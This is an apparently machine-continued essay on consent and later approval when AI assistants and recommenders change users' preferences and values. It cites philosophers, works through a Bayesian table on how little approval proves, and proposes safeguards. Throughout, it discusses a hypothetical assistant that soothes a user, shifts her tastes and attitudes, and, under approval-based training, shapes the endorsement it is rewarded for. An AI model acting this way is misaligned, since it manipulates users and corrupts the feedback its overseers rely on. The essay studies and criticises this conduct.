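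When Alice's answers at different times conflict, the most recent one isn't always the best choice. Chwang points out that a person may refuse while sober and agree the next day while drunk. He considers two other rules. The philosopher Joel Feinberg prefers the decision that the person made most voluntarily. Gerald Dworkin holds that earlier consent takes priority if it explicitly tried to rule out later dissent, which would uphold Alice's instruction.

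Chwang doubts that either rule works in every case. He imagines a creature that is confused its whole life except for five minutes of unusual clarity. It normally loves its red hat, but during those five minutes it decides the hat is demeaning and orders everyone never to let it wear the hat again. It isn't obvious that five clear minutes should govern the rest of its life. An assistant that always sided with the calmest version of Alice would face the same problem.

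Chwang makes an exception for sex, where he thinks a refusal at the time can outweigh consent the person gave earlier or would give later. Designers could treat a person's deepest values the same way. If she says she doesn't want the assistant to try to influence her religious beliefs, it should stop, even if she agreed to it last year or would be pleased with the result next year.

### Approval after the fact

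A person knows what she is being asked to approve only after the change is complete. Dworkin suggested in 1972 that a parent who overrules a child is betting that the child will one day see the wisdom of it. Carter's *Justifying Paternalism* (1977) developed this idea into a general theory of when someone may interfere with another person for that person's own good. The theory concerns coercive interference, and an assistant that soothes someone isn't coercing them, but the same question arises of whether later approval justifies what was done.

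Carter bases her theory on actual consent, which can come before or after the interference. *Paternalism and Subsequent Consent* (Van De Veer, 1979) quotes her condition, in which later consent includes being "disposed to consent" on request or on receiving a relevant piece of information. An interference could therefore satisfy this condition even if nobody ever asked for consent. This would give a company a lot of latitude, since it could rely on its own prediction of what its users would say.

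Van De Veer found it mysterious how consent given later could remove a right that someone still had when the act took place. Chwang replies that consenting to something means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to complain or seek compensation, and that people can do this afterwards as easily as beforehand. This makes consent different from gratitude. If a prankster throws your bag into a river, and neither of you knew that a poisonous scorpion had just crawled inside, you can be glad about how things turned out and still demand that he pay for the bag.

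By this standard, Alice's high ratings of her assistant are not consent. She may be glad to feel calm and still object to how the assistant calmed her. To find out, the developers would have to tell her what it did and ask whether she minds.

A more serious objection is that a change can produce its own approval. For example, someone could brainwash a stranger into liking what he did to her. Chwang's answer depends on whether the person had an opinion beforehand. If she did, the brainwashing changed her mind, and any sensible rule would give more weight to her earlier opinion. If she had none, as with a child whose parents teach her their religion, her approval counts only if it came about in the right way. Brainwashing fails this condition because it bypasses her reasoning, but Chwang leaves a general test to others.

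Many of a recommender's effects are like the child's case. Someone who had never thought about boxing before the site showed it to her has no earlier opinion to consult, so whether her consent can be trusted depends on the test that Chwang leaves open.

He also argues that later consent is no worse than prior consent, because brainwashing someone into agreeing beforehand would void that agreement too. This is true, but only later consent can be caused by the change itself, and that difference matters to designers. A company can ask someone for permission before its system has ever affected her, while anyone who approves of a change afterwards has already undergone it.

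Approval can mislead even when nobody has been manipulated. Harman discusses the objection that parents are unreliable witnesses about their own lives because they are glad their children exist. She agrees that they can reasonably be glad even if having children made their lives worse, but she thinks their testimony is still generally worth trusting. The person who came to love boxing through a recommender may be glad in the same way. She now cares about the sport and wouldn't want to lose it, but that doesn't show that her life went better.

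### How much does approval prove?

An example with invented numbers shows what approval is worth as evidence. A designer thinks there is a 50% chance that a change was good for a user. She also knows that 95% of people approve of good changes. What she should conclude depends on how many people approve of bad ones. If 90% do, the chance that the change was good, given that the user approves, is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.51

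| Share who approve of bad changes | Chance the change was good if the user approves | Chance it was good if she objects |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 51% | 33% |
| 50% | 66% | 9% |
| 20% | 83% | 6% |

In the first row, the user's approval moves the designer's belief by about one point. Bad changes that cause the user to approve of them would put a system in this row. The designer can't estimate the 90% from her own data, because she doesn't know which changes were bad.

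Surveying more people wouldn't help much. If half of the changes were good, 92.5% of users would approve, and if all of them were good, 95% would. A survey of 1,000 users has a margin of error of about 1.6 points at 92.5% approval, so even a designer who knew exactly how often users approve of good and bad changes could only estimate the share of good changes to within about 33 points. In the bottom row, the designer could use the same survey to estimate the share to within about four points.

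The designer learns more from objections than from approval in every row of the table. This fits a view in The Victorian Web's *Weak Paternalism*, which uses John Stuart Mill's example of a man about to step onto an unsafe bridge when there is no time to warn him. A bystander who doesn't know that the man would object may pull him back. If the man later condemns this, the bystander still did nothing wrong, but he may not do it again. An assistant could likewise treat an objection as a reason to stop, without treating silence or praise as a reason to continue.

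### Wanting to want something

Someone who likes a change may still wish she didn't. Ashton and Franklin call a taste a guilty pleasure if the person enjoys something but disapproves of enjoying it. If the assistant has changed Alice's appetite but left her meta-preferences alone, asking her whether she wants to like burgers this much would reveal a problem that doesn't show up in her ratings.

This works only if Alice's meta-preferences are still her own. The assistant may have influenced them too, by persuading her that people who worry about food are tiresome. Designers could then ask whether she approves of that attitude, but the assistant could have influenced her answer to that as well, and the same problem recurs at every higher level. Franklin and colleagues describe one third-level preference, a wish for one's other preferences to be consistent. That wish can't settle the question,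 because Alice can become consistent either by giving up burgers or by giving up her objection to them.

One response is that first- and second-order desires seldom change together. The economist David George (2001) argues that markets shape tastes poorly because they ignore people's desires about their desires, and that this worsens the problem of desires people wish they didn't have. His complaint makes sense only if second-order desires usually stay the same when first-order ones change. If advertisements that made people want to gamble generally made them approve of wanting to, few people would have unwanted desires. So perhaps the regress ends after one step in practice, since a system that changes what Alice wants will rarely change what she wants to want.

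Asking people whether they endorse their new preferences is a reasonable check on casinos and credit card companies, which earn money when people buy, whether or not the buyers approve of their own choices. It is a weaker check on a system that developers train on approval. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 people an unwanted taste, and 50 of them come to endorse it. Asking about endorsement would catch the other 950 cases. But if the developers then reward the assistant for endorsement, training will favour whatever it did to the 50. Preferences and endorsement may have changed separately in the past mainly because nobody was rewarded for changing both.

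Most people also have a general wish not to be manipulated, so a taste that came from manipulation conflicts with at least one of their higher preferences, even if they enjoy having it. They can judge the taste against that wish only if they find out how they acquired it.

The regress shouldn't make designers give up on meta-preferences. Outside influences shape every adult's values, and parents shape both what their children want and what their children approve of wanting. If outside influence at every level made consent worthless, nobody's consent would count. The assistant's case is worse because the assistant needs the approval it is shaping. Franklin and colleagues caution, however, that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override something the person strongly wants.

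### Keeping one's values or improving them

People want consent to protect the values they have and to let them acquire better ones, and these aims can conflict.

*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, a forum post, uses an imaginary pill to argue for protecting existing attachments. A happy person who takes the pill will abandon her career, her goals and the people she loves, but will have greater well-being for the rest of her life. The author thinks taking it could be worse for her if she would rather honour her present attachments. Parfit's young Russian would agree, since he regards his ideals as essential to who he is.

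Ashton and Franklin argue that a recommender would wrong users by denying them changes they want, as well as by imposing changes they don't. One of them, for example, dislikes mushrooms and wishes he didn't, because he feels he is missing out. Few people would object to a recommender helping him with this, but the conflict becomes serious when someone doesn't yet see that a change would be an improvement.

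*The Paradox of Empathy* (Paul, 2021) describes a version of this conflict. Anyone who cares about the truth should be open to evidence against her present beliefs. But some experiences might corrupt her mind, and if they did, she would presumably think afterwards that she had learned something. If she refuses such experiences, she may be protecting a prejudice, but if she accepts them, she may lose her judgement without knowing it. We can't tell from her later approval which happened, for the same reason that later approval gave the designer so little information in the top row of the table.

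The encyclopedia cites studies of which changes people think would make them a different person. People give the most weight to changes in moral character and personality, and they see a change as more drastic if they don't want it. They also tend to expect their future selves to be better. So someone who agrees to let an assistant change her probably has in mind changes she already considers improvements. She hasn't agreed to give up a value she holds dear, even if giving it up would be progress.

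Designers can respect this by asking separate questions about tastes and values. Alice might let her assistant introduce her to any food, music or hobby, but ask it to tell her before doing anything likely to weaken her concern for her health or her children. If it thinks one of her values is mistaken, it can say so and give its reasons. Alice can still change her own mind, but this arrangement will preserve some bad values for longer than necessary. That seems better than letting a system decide which values to replace and get the person's approval afterwards.

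### What safeguards can do

If a person records her consent before she first uses a system, that consent can't be a product of the changes the system later makes in her. Alice could write down the subjects on which the assistant may try to influence her, the methods it may use, the values it should leave alone and how she can revise the list. Someone other than the developer should keep the record, and it should have an expiry date so that it doesn't lock in her earlier preferences. The record can't cover changes that nobody foresaw, and it doesn't answer Paul's point that Alice may not know what she is agreeing to. Anyone who has used recommenders for years can no longer consent before any system has influenced her, but she can still record her consent before she uses the next one.

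If an organisation with no stake in the answer asked Alice for consent, the assistant would no longer control the request. The organisation would have no reason to choose the wording that gets the most agreement, and it could tell her what the assistant had been doing. (Parfit's Russian relied on someone less independent, since his wife would presumably have shared in the estates if she had given way.) But Alice's preferences might already have changed, and her answer would still come from the new ones.

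A reversible trial deals with the lack of information. Someone who uses an assistant for a month and then stops knows first-hand what it is like. Ideally, her preferences would return to what they were, but she would remember the month, so she could compare life with and without the assistant by her original standards. The brief shift in values that Rahman and colleagues measured would allow this, but the effects of X's algorithmic feed probably would not, since switching it off did little to people's views. So being able to cancel a feed like that doesn't make a trial of it reversible. Developers could check whether a trial is reversible by randomly assigning some people to use a system and then stop, and comparing them weeks later with people who never started.

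Asking people after time away from the system reduces its influence on their answers. If constant soothing is what keeps Alice content with her diet, a month without it might bring her doubts back. In the table, if time away lowered the share of people who approve of bad changes from 90% to 50%, the probability that an approved change is good would rise from 51% to 66%, still well short of proof. In the first few days, Alice may miss the assistant without endorsing what it did. How long a break people need is unknown, because the longer studies of chatbot users did not follow them afterwards.

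A right to withdraw limits how far a change can go, but only for people who notice the change and object. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, participants' opinions of the chatbots did not predict whose values had shifted, so many people would have no reason to withdraw. Designers could instead make the assistant's permission to influence someone lapse every few months unless she renews it. The independent organisation could ask her whether to renew after a break from the assistant, and show her what she wrote before she started using it. Even then, withdrawing would leave Alice with the preferences she has by that time. The assistant would stop soothing her, but her old concern about her health might not come back.
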